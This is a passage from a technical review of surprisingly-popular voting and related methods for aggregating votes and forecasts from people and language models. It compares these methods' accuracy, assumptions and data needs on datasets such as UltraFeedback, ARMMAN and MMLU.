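| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 85.8% |

On the two datasets with two answers, ISP's gain probably comes entirely from breaking ties. If every pair of models agrees at least half the time, each weight is between 0.5 and 1, so three models always outweigh one. ISP and majority voting can then differ only on two-to-two splits, where majority voting picks at random. On UltraFeedback, ISP corrected 2,369 of the majority's errors and introduced 1,762 new ones, so it was right in 57% of the cases where the two rules differed.

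A simulation with four models of different accuracy shows the same mechanism. With two possible answers, majority voting was right 85.1% of the time, ISP 90.5% and SP 79.9%. Compared with majority voting, ISP gained about as much accuracy as SP lost, which is expected if the two methods break ties in opposite directions.

The results differ for weaker models, where SP beat majority voting in 15 of 16 model combinations on UltraFeedback, four on ARMMAN and none on MMLU. SP probably succeeded in these cases because of the models' bias towards certain option labels. GPT-3.5, for example, chose option A in 76% of the ARMMAN cases. Unlike majority voting, SP and ISP subtract the extra votes that option A usually gets. This is some evidence that SP voting can help language models, but by correcting label bias rather than revealing hidden knowledge.

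#### Assumptions

The main proof assumes that every model is at least as accurate as guessing, that the order of the options doesn't matter, and that the models' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Ai and colleagues extend it to questions of varying difficulty, on which models tend to fail together. They also prove that the correct answer's average lead is larger under ISP than under majority voting, but a larger lead doesn't guarantee better accuracy. For example, four equally accurate models have equal weights, so when there are two possible answers, both rules always select the same answer or tie.

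Shared mistakes remain a problem. On 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of the four strongest models chose the same wrong option, ISP was right 18.7% of the time, majority voting 17.2%, and weighting by estimated accuracy 24.8%.

### Inferring the possible worlds

McCoy and Prelec keep people's forecasts but treat them as noisy evidence. Their statistical model uses many possible values for each world's prior probability and for the share of people in that world who would receive each kind of evidence. For each set of values, it calculates how probable the observed votes and forecasts would be. The model then produces a probability for each answer, whereas the SP rule only selects a winner.

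On the 490 questions from the seven human studies, the model made 27% fewer errors than majority voting. Its answers did not differ significantly from those of SP voting, but its probabilities were more accurate than treating each SP answer as certain. A version that covers many questions at once also estimates how likely each person is to receive the correct evidence. Those estimates correlated at 0.79 with people's actual accuracy.

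The model allows for random noise in the forecasts but not for a consistent bias. If everyone's forecasts had the same uniform pull, its estimates could wrongly show a close vote in both worlds. McCoy and Prelec suggest adding a calibration parameter, taken from an existing model of human judgment, that multiplies a probability's log-odds. With two answers, that parameter is the sharpening exponent γ, and values below 1 would describe flat forecasts. Data from one question probably would not be enough to tell biased forecasts from unusual worlds, so estimating the parameter would take many questions.

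A later version, *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model of Crowd Wisdom*, appeared in 2023. Both versions are designed for respondents who each vote and forecast. If a language model were the only forecaster, the statistical model would need to describe the source of the forecast differently.

### Trusting the group that forecasts better

People who know the answer may also know more about what others think. Zhang, Jahani and colleagues turn this idea into a selection rule in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*. Each person gives the probability that a statement is true and predicts the average probability that others will give. The rule groups people by whether they think the statement is true or false, and selects the answer of the group whose average prediction is more accurate.

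In their example, six people give a statement an average probability of 60%. The two who think the statement is false predict, on average, that this figure will be 55%, and the four who think it is true predict 75%. "False" wins because its supporters' average prediction is off by 5 points, while the other group's is off by 15.

The researchers tested the rule on 89 people's answers to 50 questions about state capitals. It made two errors, compared with 24 for majority voting and apparently five for SP voting. The text lists seven error counts for six rival methods, so it is unclear which count belongs to SP voting. On 500 science statements, the rule did about as well as SP voting and other advanced methods. The proof assumes that people with more accurate answers also make more accurate predictions about others, which was true in both datasets.

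Biased forecasts can still mislead this rule. When applied to vote shares in the Philadelphia example, it selects the wrong answer, "yes", once every forecast has a pull weight above 0.2, while SP voting does so only above about 0.29. In the two-worlds example, the rule withstands more compression than SP voting, with the result flipping at a γ of about 2.5 instead of 1.87. The rule works by comparing forecasts, so it can't be used when a language model supplies a single forecast for everyone.

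### Keeping every simulated answer

Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, train a small neural network to correct the answers of simulated survey respondents. GPT-4o answers each question as 50 different people. The network receives all 50 answers and a numerical representation of the question's text, and learns to predict the average human answer. Using all 50 answers instead of their average preserves information about how much the simulated people disagree.

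On 385 American opinion questions, the average error fell from 0.62 of a step on the answer scale to 0.31. (The paper describes its errors as points out of 100, but its accuracy figures fit only if the errors are hundredths of a step.) The error was 0.36 when the network received only the average of the simulated answers, and 0.47 when it received only the question's text. Much of the improvement therefore comes from learning how people answer particular kinds of question. In an SP vote, this learning would move the forecast toward the votes.

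The average is enough to recover the vote shares on a yes-or-no question, but not on a question with more than two options. A population split evenly between 1 and 5 on a five-point scale has the same average as one in which everyone chooses 3. The method also requires the simulated answers to vary, because 50 identical answers contain no more information than one.

### Data requirements and tests

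None of these studies used corrected model forecasts in an SP vote. The table shows what each method would need and the closest test so far.

| Method | Error it addresses | Data it needs | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting the pull formula | Uniform pull | Questions with people's votes and forecasts | None |
| Temperature scaling | Consensus compression, or flat forecasts if the temperature is below 1 | The same | Model probabilities against human answers |
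| Regression on survey data | Either error, if it is consistent | The same; the published version used answers only | Model forecasts against survey answers |
| ISP | Neither; it avoids stated forecasts | The same models' answers to many questions | Model votes, with expected votes based on agreement |
| McCoy and Prelec's model | Random noise; either error only with the proposed parameter | A vote and a forecast from each respondent | Human votes and forecasts |
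| Selecting the group that forecasts better | Neither directly | Separate forecasts from supporters of each answer | Human answers and forecasts |
| Keeping every simulated answer | Overly uniform simulated respondents, if some variety remains | Many simulated answers per question, and human answers to a training set | Predicted against actual average answers |
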